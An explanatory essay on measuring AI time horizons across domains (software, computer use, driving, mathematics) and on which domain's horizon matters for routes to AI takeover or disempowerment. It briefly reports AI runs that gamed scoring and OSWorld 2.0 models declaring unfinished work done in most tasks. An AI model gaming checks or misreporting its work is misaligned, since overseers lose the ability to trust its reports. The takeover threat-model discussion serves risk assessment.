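# AI time horizons in different domains, and which of them matters for misalignment risk

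## What a time horizon measures and what misalignment risk means

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can do by how long those tasks take a skilled person. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025, using tasks drawn mostly from software work. METR's time horizon for software tasks, the headline horizon, is now among the best-known measures of AI progress. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put it at about a working week in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

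A time horizon is always specific to a domain, a family of tasks that draw on similar skills and that evaluators test together. In some domains it is far shorter than in software. Suppose an AI system can handle week-long software tasks but only hour-long tasks in another domain. To judge the risk that it could escape human control, we need to know which of the two figures matters. That depends partly on what a time horizon measures, which is easy to misread.

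### From timed people to a fitted curve

METR starts by estimating how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which reports the original measurement, used 170 tasks, most of them from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 97 came from a collection called HCAST and take a person between one minute and about 30 hours. Another seven are machine learning research problems from RE-Bench, each set at eight hours. METR wrote the other 66, which are steps of one to 30 seconds, to place old and weak models on the same scale. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes about three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, when the rules must be inferred from examples, takes 56 minutes. Making a trading simulator run 30 times faster with custom graphics-chip code takes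 eight hours.

The people METR timed were professionals in those same fields, with about five years of experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Contractors worked on the longer tasks in the same computing environment as the AI systems, while METR recorded their screens and paid bonuses for success and speed. METR's own staff did the shortest tasks. Together they made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow person. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks for which they had no usable timings.

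These people were skilled but new to the material, which affects what an "hour" means. METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to solve a handful of real problems from METR's own code base. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. METR's running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, therefore advises readers to treat a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer, who lacks a long-serving employee's background.

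METR then tests AI systems on the tasks. It connects each model to a scaffold, a program that lets the model run commands and see the results. METR ran each model about eight times per task in the original paper and now runs it six times. Each run has a time limit and a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write. A program scores the result, and METR converts the score into a success or failure. Reviewers also look for runs in which the AI gamed the scoring instead of doing the work.

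What remains is a list of task lengths with a success rate beside each. To turn the list into a single number, METR fits a curve of this form for each AI system:

success probability = σ(β · (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the length of the task, in skilled human working time, and the fit gives h and β. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where e is about 2.718, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Logarithms to base 2 count doublings, so the bracket is the number of doublings from t to h. (Kwa and colleagues write the logarithm without a base, but a different base would only rescale β.) When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

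The slope, β, states how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. It also fixes the distance between the 50% horizon and the 80% horizon, the length at which the curve predicts success four times in five. The function σ reaches 0.8 when its input is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. With β = 0.6, the task must then be 1.39 / 0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings shorter than h, and 2.3 doublings are a factor of about five. A system with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 2 hours. The rest of that system's curve looks like this:

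| Task length for a skilled person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 88% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 5 hours | 65% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 35% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

The example is close to real cases. A revised version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, which corresponds to slopes of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. The gap widens quickly at higher reliability. On the curve in the table, the 99% horizon would be about three minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could sway the result.

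### Reading the number

The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not how long an AI system can work unattended. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, not one long task, because a thousand people could divide them up. The long tasks METR has in mind are more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

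A 50% horizon mostly describes a mixture of tasks the system can do and tasks it cannot. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes when METR looked at its record on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again therefore helps less than it would if every attempt at every task had an even chance of success.

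The formula also assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for the AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This matters more for interpreting how fast today's strongest systems reached their current horizons than for assessing the systems themselves, since they are well past the flat range.

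### The headline horizon from 2025 to spring 2026

The March 2025 paper reported a 50% horizon of just under an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time. It also reported that the best available horizon had doubled about every seven months (212 days) since 2019, the trend that made the measure famous. The revised paper added OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of around 110 minutes, and put the doubling time at 207 days.

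By the end of 2025 the strongest models were succeeding at most of the suite. In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced it with a larger version, Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take people eight hours or more, up from 14 in the old suite. Timing people on tasks that long is slow and expensive, and METR had done so for only five of the 31; the other times are estimates. On the new suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 solely because it was re-measured on the new suite.

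METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best systems solved most of its hardest tasks and its scores barely distinguished them. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, had guessed in January that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged her forecast much too conservative. She did not take the 12 hours literally, since the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite, where only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

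The growth rate of time horizons is much more certain than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while treating the human completion times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for the people who failed would raise them by 28 to 47%.

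The estimated growth rate changes when the tasks change. For models released since 2023, METR's old suite gave a doubling time of 165 days and the new one gave 131, although the two suites share most of their tasks. METR attributes the difference to the added tasks, which probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If changing some of the tasks in a software suite can shift the estimate this much, switching to another kind of work could shift it a good deal more. METR also expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

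### The danger in question

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. A time horizon measures what a system can do when it tries, not whether it is misaligned. A long horizon therefore makes misalignment more dangerous, but no more or less likely.

The outcomes people fear from misaligned AI systems differ in speed and force. Takeover means that AI systems seize decisive control against human wishes. Disempowerment is broader and means that humans lose effective control over their future, either through a takeover or because AI systems gradually replace them in the economy, the state and culture. A route is one way takeover or disempowerment could happen, together with the abilities it requires. For each domain a route draws on, the threshold is the time horizon an AI system would need in that domain for the route to become feasible.

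A hypothetical route to AI takeover might require a week's worth of software work and a day's worth of skilled negotiation with people who are on their guard. A system with a one-week horizon in software and a one-hour horizon in negotiation would meet the software threshold but not the negotiation threshold, and doubling its software horizon would not change that. A route that required only the software work would already be available to it. No one can measure these thresholds the way METR measures horizons, because there has been no takeover to learn from, so any number given for one is a judgment.

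A threshold also has to specify a success rate. If a system can attempt a break-in many times without anyone noticing, a low rate may be enough, and the 23% chance at a 40-hour task in the table above is already worrying. If one visible failure would lead people to shut the system down, it needs a high success rate, which the same system reaches only on tasks of a few minutes.

Kwa and colleagues at METR cautiously connected the headline horizon to catastrophic risk. They chose one month of work, about 167 hours, as a milestone, partly because a new employee needs roughly that long to become useful. A working week is about two doublings short of a month. They could not rule out that a system able to do month-long tasks, even at 50% reliability, would transform society and potentially be capable of catastrophic harm. They added that their projection was for a one-month horizon on software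 tasks, which is a lower bar than outperforming most experts given a month on any task, though they thought a system that met the lower bar might well be highly capable in general.

The tasks in the suite give reason to take that caution seriously. None involves working with or against other autonomous agents, very few penalize a single mistake, and the environment mostly stays the same until the AI acts. An attempt to seize control would presumably meet opponents who react, and some mistakes would be irreversible.

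Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", including novelty, scarce resources and the need to coordinate in real time, to test how much these features affect AI performance. The average task had about three of them, whereas the researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Each additional feature was associated with a success rate roughly eight percentage points lower than the task's length alone would predict. Progress over time was similar on messier and less messy tasks, and success on those under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both groups. But no task had more than eight of the features, so the results don't show how AI systems perform on the messiest tasks.

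## One method applied to nine benchmarks: how far horizons differ

The level and growth of the headline horizon could be specific to software work and research. AI ability varies widely even between activities that look alike. Computers beat the best chess players in 1997 but the best Go players only in 2016, and chess engines plausibly have horizons of years. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* used the same scale of human working time to estimate horizons for science questions, contest mathematics, driving and using a computer through its screen.

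For this study, METR chose nine existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare AI systems, and ran almost no new tests. Each benchmark needed public scores for many of the leading systems and some way to estimate how long its tasks take people.

### From a percentage to a horizon

METR knows how each AI system did on each task in its own suite. Public leaderboards often give much less, sometimes only a single percentage for the whole benchmark, so METR needed two ways to fit the curve.

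Where scores existed for individual tasks, or separately for easy and hard ones, METR used maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the horizon h and the slope β that make the observed scores most probable. If a system succeeds on 80% of five-minute tasks and 50% of 40-minute tasks, its 50% horizon is 40 minutes. Its odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1 over three doublings of task length, which gives a slope of about 0.46.

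When only an overall score is available, it can't determine both the slope and the horizon, so METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own suite. With that slope, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. METR then searched for the horizon at which the curve's average prediction equals the actual score. Only one horizon fits, because a longer horizon always raises the predicted score.

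Take an invented benchmark on which 30% of tasks take people 30 seconds, 40% take two minutes and 30% take eight minutes. An AI system scores 42% overall. The search goes like this:

| Horizon tried | Success at 30 seconds | Success at 2 minutes | Success at 8 minutes | Predicted overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 77% | 50% | 23% | 50% (too high) |
| 1 minute | 65% | 35% | 14% | 38% (too low) |
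| 90 seconds | 72% | 44% | 19% | 45% (too high) |
| 76 seconds | 69% | 40% | 17% | 42% |

These numbers are roughly modeled on *OSWorld* (2024), a benchmark of 369 everyday computer tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. The AI does them with a mouse and keyboard. About 29% of the tasks take people under a minute, 40% take one to three minutes and 30% take longer. The essay *Where's my ten minute AGI?* put the best systems' score at a little over 40%.

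The assumed slope matters little when a system scores near the middle of the range. In the example, the horizon would be 55 seconds with a slope of 0.3 and 85 seconds with a slope of 1.0. At a score of 90%, however, the horizon would be 6.5 hours with a slope of 0.3, 37 minutes with 0.6 and 16 minutes with 1.0. All three horizons are longer than the benchmark's longest tasks. METR warns that the method can produce large errors far from a benchmark's median task length, and that many of its horizons are extrapolations of this kind.

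The growth rate also depends on the slope. When *OSWorld* appeared, the best system scored about 12%. On the invented benchmark, a rise from 12% to 42% is 5.8 doublings of the horizon if the slope is 0.3, 3.2 if it is 0.6, and 2.3 if it is 1.0. An error in the assumed slope could therefore make progress in computer use look nearly twice as fast as it was, or about half as fast.

METR tested the shortcut of estimating horizons from overall scores alone on benchmarks where it had fuller data. On its own suite, these estimates were always within a factor of two of the originals, and usually within 25%. For contest mathematics, science questions and competitive programming, they showed faster growth than estimates based on the detailed data. Missing scores for early 2024 models probably explain the difference in mathematics, and slopes that differ from 0.6 explain the other two.

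Multiple-choice tests need a correction for guessing. With c as the chance of guessing correctly, the curve becomes:

success probability = c + (1 − c) · σ(β · (log₂ h − log₂ t))

METR set c to 1/n for questions with n options and to zero for open answers. For the AIME, an American school mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, it used 1/1000. On a test with four options, a system facing questions as long as its horizon would score 62.5%, because it would guess correctly on a quarter of the half it couldn't solve.

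METR also changed how it counted human time. The original measurement used only successful attempts, which understates the length of tasks that many people fail. Where METR had usable success rates, it divided the human time by the share of people who succeeded. This gives the expected total time if people tried the task one after another until somebody succeeded. The students who attempted *OSWorld* succeeded on 72.36% of tasks, so METR lengthened every task by 38%. The same correction would raise the 76-second horizon in the example to about 106 seconds.

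Driving required a different calculation, because a car's software doesn't attempt a list of separate tasks. METR used drivers' reports on Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software (FSD), which a website collected from surveys and two tracking apps. METR counted an hour of driving without a disengagement (when the software stops driving) as success at an hour-long task. If disengagements come at a constant rate and k minutes apart on average, the chance of going t minutes without one is e^(−t/k), which falls to one half when t is about 0.69k. One disengagement an hour would thus mean a 50% horizon of about 42 minutes.

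For each domain METR then drew a trend through the record-setting systems only, those with a longer horizon than any system before them.

### What METR found in 2025

| Kind of work | Sources | Result, as of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, software and competitive programming | GPQA Diamond, MATH, Mock AIME, METR's own suite, LiveCodeBench | 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every 2 to 6 months |
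| Operating a computer by its screen | OSWorld, WebArena | Horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, growing at a similar rate |
| Driving | Tesla FSD records | About 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months |

METR's own suite, the source of the headline horizon, sat in the middle of the first group, with a horizon of about 100 minutes and a doubling time of roughly four months since 2024. Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for the AIME, had a doubling time of about three months. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential. It left out questions about videos, where human time (which METR approximated with the video's length) barely predicted difficulty.

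Computer use was the exception in horizon length, at a minute or two, which is 40 to 100 times shorter than in the first group. This fits METR's description of computer use as about two years behind, since a horizon that doubles every four months doubles six times in two years, growing by a factor of 64.

Inaccurate clicking is one possible reason for the gap. In a sample of 550 failures, *OSWorld* found inaccurate clicks in more than three quarters, often after the AI had written a detailed and correct plan. The same systems did comparatively well on tasks they could finish by typing commands, such as monitoring the processor for 30 seconds. But clicking can't be the whole explanation. *WebArena* (2023) is a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of shopping, forum and other websites. Horizons there were also very short, even though the benchmark lets an AI choose a button by its number instead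 of its position on the screen.

The difference in growth rates may matter more than the difference in the horizons themselves. A system with a two-minute horizon needs about ten doublings to reach a 40-hour working week. That takes about three and a half years at one doubling every four months, and 17 years at the pace of Tesla's software. Kwa and colleagues made the same point about software tasks, calculating from a 39-minute horizon and the growth rate of the time that a one-month horizon was 4.8 years away. Halving the starting horizon would add about 0.6 years to that wait, while halving the growth rate would add 4.8 years.

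METR concluded that even domains where AI could replace people for only seconds or minutes might reach horizons of days to weeks within five years. Computer use would do so if its measured trend holds. The driving data don't support that forecast, though they may reflect Tesla's progress more than that of self-driving in general. METR thought Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, was probably far ahead, but Waymo doesn't publish the data needed to calculate its horizon. Since 2017 it has claimed thousands of miles between interventions, without making clear what counts as an intervention. Taken at face value, even 1,000 miles at the 30 miles an hour METR assumed for city driving would mean a horizon of about 23 hours.

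### How METR obtained the human times

Every horizon in the study depends on how long people take, and the quality of that information varies enormously. Counting METR's own suite and the Tesla records, the study drew on eleven sources:

| Source | Where the human times came from | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own suite | Professionals' recorded attempts at most tasks | Timed |
| OSWorld | Students' attempts, as summarized in the original paper | Timed |
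| WebArena | Published recordings of people doing the tasks | Timed |
| MATH (contest problems) | Thomas Kwa's own attempts at 28 problems | Timed, one person |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | The mean of two experts' time annotations for each question | Annotated |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to public software) | Developers' estimates of how long a repair would take | Annotated |
| Mock AIME | The exam's three hours, divided among 15 questions by assumption | Guessed |
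| LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles) | Kwa's rough memory of similar puzzles: 8, 20 or 40 minutes by difficulty | Guessed |
| Video-MME (questions about videos) | The length of the video | Substitute |
| RLBench (robot tasks) | The length of the demonstrations | Substitute |
| Tesla FSD | Miles driven, at 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways | Calculated |

SWE-bench Verified shows most clearly how inaccurate annotated task times can be. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers reviewed candidate tasks and estimated how long each repair would take. Of the 500 tasks that OpenAI kept, 196 were estimated to take under 15 minutes and 45 over an hour. Kwa and colleagues had earlier assumed that the under-15-minute tasks typically took 3.9 minutes. When they paid people to do four of them, the times were 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean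 of 32.9. Two tasks estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours, much as predicted.

So the estimates for short tasks were about eight times too low, while those for long tasks were about right. Weak models solve mainly short tasks, so this error makes their estimated horizons too short and makes later models seem to have improved faster than they did. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and more than six minutes on their tasks, while the stronger o1 had horizons of 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 39 minutes on their tasks.

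The six retimed tasks are weak evidence. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that these tasks make up about 1% of the benchmark and that nobody recorded how well the engineers knew the code. The annotators estimated times for a developer who had already spent a few hours with the code, so part of the eightfold error may come from timing engineers who knew it less well, rather than from careless estimates.

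Task lengths remain uncertain even when people are timed. For *WebArena*, five graduate students attempted 170 tasks, taking 110 seconds on average and succeeding on 78%. *OSWorld* had students attempt 100 tasks from the same benchmark and reported a median of 35 seconds and a success rate of 88%. The two times could both be right, since a few slow tasks can pull an average far above a median. But using the average as the typical task length would give a horizon about three times as long as using the median.

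The correction for human failures also adds uncertainty. METR increased the time estimate for every *OSWorld* task by 38%, although the students succeeded on 85% of tasks under a minute and only 50% of those over three minutes. Correcting each group separately would increase the estimates by 18% for the short tasks and 100% for the long ones.

The effect is larger on Mock AIME. METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, which gives a range of roughly 5 to 24 minutes. It then estimated success rates for a person who solves about 10 of the 15 questions, from 98% on the first question to 10% on the last. Dividing the times by those rates gives about four hours for the last question, which is longer than the entire exam. METR acknowledges that the times would be shorter if it had used top scorers as the standard. It chose the weaker contestant to match the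 level of the people it had timed for other benchmarks.

METR didn't correct its own suite in this way, because many of the people it timed had failed for reasons that don't apply to AI systems, such as giving up early or lacking the right expertise. That may make the software horizon look short compared with the mathematics one. Choices like these could fully account for a two- or threefold difference between two benchmarks in the first group, but a 40- to 100-fold difference is harder to explain this way, since it exceeds even the eightfold error in the SWE-bench estimates.

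### Limits on what the study covers

METR expects all of its benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same domain. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, so developers can readily train AI systems on similar ones. Brand and Denain report that 87% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for example, are bug fixes, that experienced engineers could finish about 90% in under an hour, and that nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django. The selection process removed many vague requests, which are a normal part of an engineer's job. METR couldn't say how much longer horizons are on benchmarks than on real work, or whether horizons on real work grow more slowly.

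Familiarity with the tasks can also inflate scores, and a horizon calculated from inflated scores partly measures memory. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports evidence that models that saw the problems in training are more likely to solve them, and the company has stopped publishing results on the benchmark.

Leaderboards add another kind of noise. Many combine results from different scaffolds, which can change scores a great deal. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored between 2.7% and 28.3% on a smaller version of SWE-bench, depending on the scaffold. Some leaderboards also lack the best models of their time, and if the early scores are too low as a result, later growth looks faster. METR's earliest entry for LiveCodeBench, for example, was Claude 3 Haiku, though the larger Claude 3 Opus would plausibly have done much better.

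The choice of domains may favor fast progress too. Researchers plausibly build more benchmarks for abilities they expect to improve soon than for those where AI is stuck. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mostly on skills that none of the nine benchmarks tests. METR considered such omissions more serious than the noise in its estimates, because when AI could automate AI research or the wider economy probably depends on the last skills it acquires.

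Those last skills would presumably come from domains where horizons are still short. METR could measure only one such domain, computer use, so it couldn't tell whether domains that start far behind tend to catch up or stall.

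## Where the domains stand in 2026 and whether the gaps are closing

A lagging domain catches up only if its time horizon doubles faster than the leader's. If both double at the same pace, the ratio between them stays constant and the lagging domain trails by a fixed delay. For example, a horizon 50 times shorter than the leader's is log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 doublings behind, or about 23 months if both double every four months. By the time the lagging domain reaches the leader's present horizon, the leader's will have grown another 50-fold.

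A lagging domain can end up fewer months behind software even if the ratio between their time horizons stays the same. The essay *METR Time Horizons* argues that software horizons used to double every seven months and have doubled about every three and a half since 2024. If a lagging domain sped up equally, a 50-fold gap would mean a delay of about 20 months instead of about 40, but AI ability would be just as uneven at any given moment.

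Unequal growth changes the gap itself. In t months a horizon with a doubling time of T months grows by a factor of 2^(t/T). Over 20 months, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold and one that doubles every 20 months grows twofold, so the gap between them widens 16-fold. The table starts from a 50-fold gap and a leading domain that doubles every four months:

| Doubling time of the lagging domain | Its growth in 20 months | Gap after 20 months |
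|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 102-fold | 16-fold |
| 4 months | 32-fold | 50-fold |
| 8 months | 5.7-fold | 283-fold |
| 20 months | 2-fold | 800-fold |

A lagging domain can take years to catch up, even if its time horizon grows faster than the leader's. If its horizon doubled every three months and the leader's every four, closing a 50-fold gap would take more than five and a half years.

METR's 2025 estimates put computer use near the second row, and Tesla's driving software had the growth rate in the last row. There are now enough computer-use results to check the forecast.

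### Computer use

AI systems now outscore people on *OSWorld*, the benchmark METR used. In 2025 the best system solved a little over 40% of it, against about 72% for the students who tried it. *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, expected scores above 85% by the end of that year, but systems took some months longer to reach that level. R&D World (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 85.0% in June 2026 on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed the top system at 90.2% in August.

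Scores this high are weak evidence about the horizon, because on such short tasks the estimate depends mostly on the assumed slope. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), from the XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, provides a better test because its tasks are longer. It has 108 tasks with a median length of about 1.6 hours, 48 times the original's. In one, the AI has to file a travel expense claim. It reads the company's policy, fills in an old-fashioned web portal, matches receipts in an email account to charges at a bank, reacts to a message that arrives halfway through, and asks the user about inconsistent evidence. Each task has about 27 checkpoints, and the strict score counts only tasks on which the AI passes all of them. The best strict score in the paper was 20.6%, by Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified.

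The paper also breaks down the strict scores of some other models by how long the tasks take people:

| Human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24% | 20% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19% | 19% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 17% | 17% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5% | 5% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% |

Success rates are not near 50% in any group of tasks, so a 50% horizon has to be extrapolated. The XLANG Lab doesn't offer one, but METR's shortcut for estimating a horizon from an overall score gives a rough figure. If the tasks in the five groups take 25, 65, 110, 150 and 230 minutes, and the slope is METR's usual 0.6, Claude Opus 4.8's score of 20.6% corresponds to a horizon of about 15 minutes. A slope of 0.3 would give 3.5 minutes, and a slope of 1.0 would give 26.

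Reported scores had risen by September. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of the tasks, according to Vellum, a software company that reproduced Anthropic's figures. The same calculation gives a time horizon of about 55 minutes, or 38 to 65 minutes across the same range of slopes. But Steel.dev, which keeps a leaderboard for the benchmark, notes that Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading, so this score isn't directly comparable with the earlier 20.6%. Claude Fable 5 was already out in June and scored 36.1% in Anthropic's table, so most of the apparent rise can't be progress made over the summer.

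These estimates are close to what we would expect if computer use and software horizons had grown at the same rate. A horizon of one to two minutes in March 2025 that doubled every four months would have reached 13 to 27 minutes by June 2026 and 23 to 45 minutes by September. The headline horizon had grown about 44-fold by November, from 55 minutes to about a 40-hour working week. So computer use seems to have kept pace with software, and the gap is probably about as wide as it was in 2025. The evidence is weak because the two benchmarks measured human times differently. *OSWorld* reported students' actual times, while the times for *OSWORLD 2.0* come from two annotators per task, who each chose a range such as 10 to 30 minutes. The timing alone could account for a twofold or threefold difference in either direction.

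Partial scores make the gap look much smaller. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives the model 72.6% on *OSWORLD 2.0*, almost exactly the students' score on the original benchmark. That figure is average partial credit on a subset of tasks that work offline. Partial credit can be much higher than the share of tasks completed. For example, Steel.dev lists an agent from Simular at 73.0% partial credit and 28.25% of tasks completed.

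The reasons for failure have changed too. In 2025 inaccurate clicking looked like a large part of the problem. In the *OSWORLD 2.0* runs, GPT-5.5 had trouble reading the screen or finding things on it in only 20% of tasks, though Claude Opus 4.7 did in 46%. Both models left a final result that was wrong in some detail in about 85% of tasks, and in about 80% they stopped too early or declared unfinished work done. GPT-5.5 assigned these labels and people checked them. The models dropped instructions, missed messages that arrived during the work, and guessed when they could have asked. They spent less than 7% of their effort on noticing and fixing their own mistakes.

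GPT-5.5 worked mainly through code, files or programming interfaces, rather than the screen, on 71% of the computer-use tasks. This means a computer-use benchmark partly measures software skill, which may be one reason the time horizons for computer use and software have grown together.

### Visual and spatial tasks

Scores on visual tasks have improved quickly, but they aren't paired with human completion times, so they can't be used to calculate a time horizon. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding small items on the screens of professional software, up from 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of transcribing printed string quartets, scored from 0 to 1, Astra scored 0.84, up from Sol's 0.19.

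Precise vision no longer stands out as a weakness in longer work either. On the *OSWORLD 2.0* tasks that depend on it, such as reconstructing an object in design software, GPT-5.5 earned 51% partial credit, slightly above its 49.5% average across all tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 44%, about five points below its average. Scores were lowest on tasks where the AI had to work out or keep track of information that the instructions didn't state.

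Spatial puzzles have produced the most striking and most disputed result. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it, while Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%. OpenAI ran the test in its own scaffold, with two settings changed to resemble real use more closely. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the same model scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold that the test's organizers use for every developer. Either score is a large advance, but a 37-point difference between scaffolds is a reason to be cautious about any trend that compares models run in different ones. ARC-AGI-3 also compares AI systems with people by number of actions rather than time, which is a sensible measure for a game but can't be converted into a time horizon.

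### Driving and robots

The gap is most likely to be widening in driving, though no measurement since 2025 confirms it. If Tesla's software kept to METR's estimated doubling time of 20 months, its horizon grew about 1.7-fold between July 2025 and November 2026. The headline horizon grew about 24-fold over the same period, from roughly 100 minutes to a working week, which would make the gap 14 times wider. Tesla's progress may well have sped up since, but its cars still need a supervisor. Fortune (2026) reported in a headline that the company's fine print requires the 93-year-old driver in one of its advertisements to watch the road.

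The evidence is even weaker for robots. METR's 2025 study had no human completion times for its only robotics benchmark, RLBench, which tests simulated robot arms rather than physical robots. The benchmark results don't show whether robots are catching up with other domains or stalling.

### Mathematics

Mathematics was already in the leading group in 2025 and has since pulled further ahead. The best evidence comes from scores on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI. The top score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8%.

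Converting these scores into horizon growth requires an assumption about the slope. Suppose for simplicity that every problem takes people equally long. With a slope of 0.6, a rise from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months is 11 doublings of the horizon, or one every five or six weeks. With a slope of 1.0, it is 6.7 doublings, or one about every nine weeks. Both are faster than the three-month doubling time METR had found for contest mathematics. The revision of the problems makes the comparison less exact, but the revision would have to account for much of the rise to bring growth down to the pace in software.

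The level of the horizon is much harder to estimate. On the same assumption, a score of 97.6% puts the horizon at 13 times the length of a typical problem if the slope is 1.0, and at 72 times if the slope is 0.6. FrontierMath is saturated, and a harder test would have to use problems that few people can solve.

AI systems are now solving problems that no one had solved. OpenAI published two results on prime numbers with the launch of GPT-6 Astra. In the first, the model helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart. The best known bound had been 246 for more than a decade, until the mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240. The second result improves a term in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, which had stood for more than 80 years.

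Results like these can't be placed on the horizon scale, because METR bases a task's length on the time taken by people who succeed at it, and nobody has succeeded at an unsolved problem. The hours mathematicians spent on the question are unknown and can't be inferred from the 80 years without an improvement. Solving a chosen problem also doesn't show what share of comparable problems the system would solve. The mathematics horizon is long, and the proofs rule out any estimate of a few hours, but nobody can say whether it is months or years.

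### The best model depends on the domain

The differences between domains are large enough to change which model ranks first. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a general index of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and publishes separate versions for mathematics and software. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how they work. The general index assumes a curve much like METR's:

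predicted score = σ(α · (C − D))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. For the mathematics index, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's D and α fixed and re-estimates C from the mathematics scores alone. A model with a mathematics index of 170 therefore does as well on mathematics benchmarks as would be expected of a model with a general index of 170.

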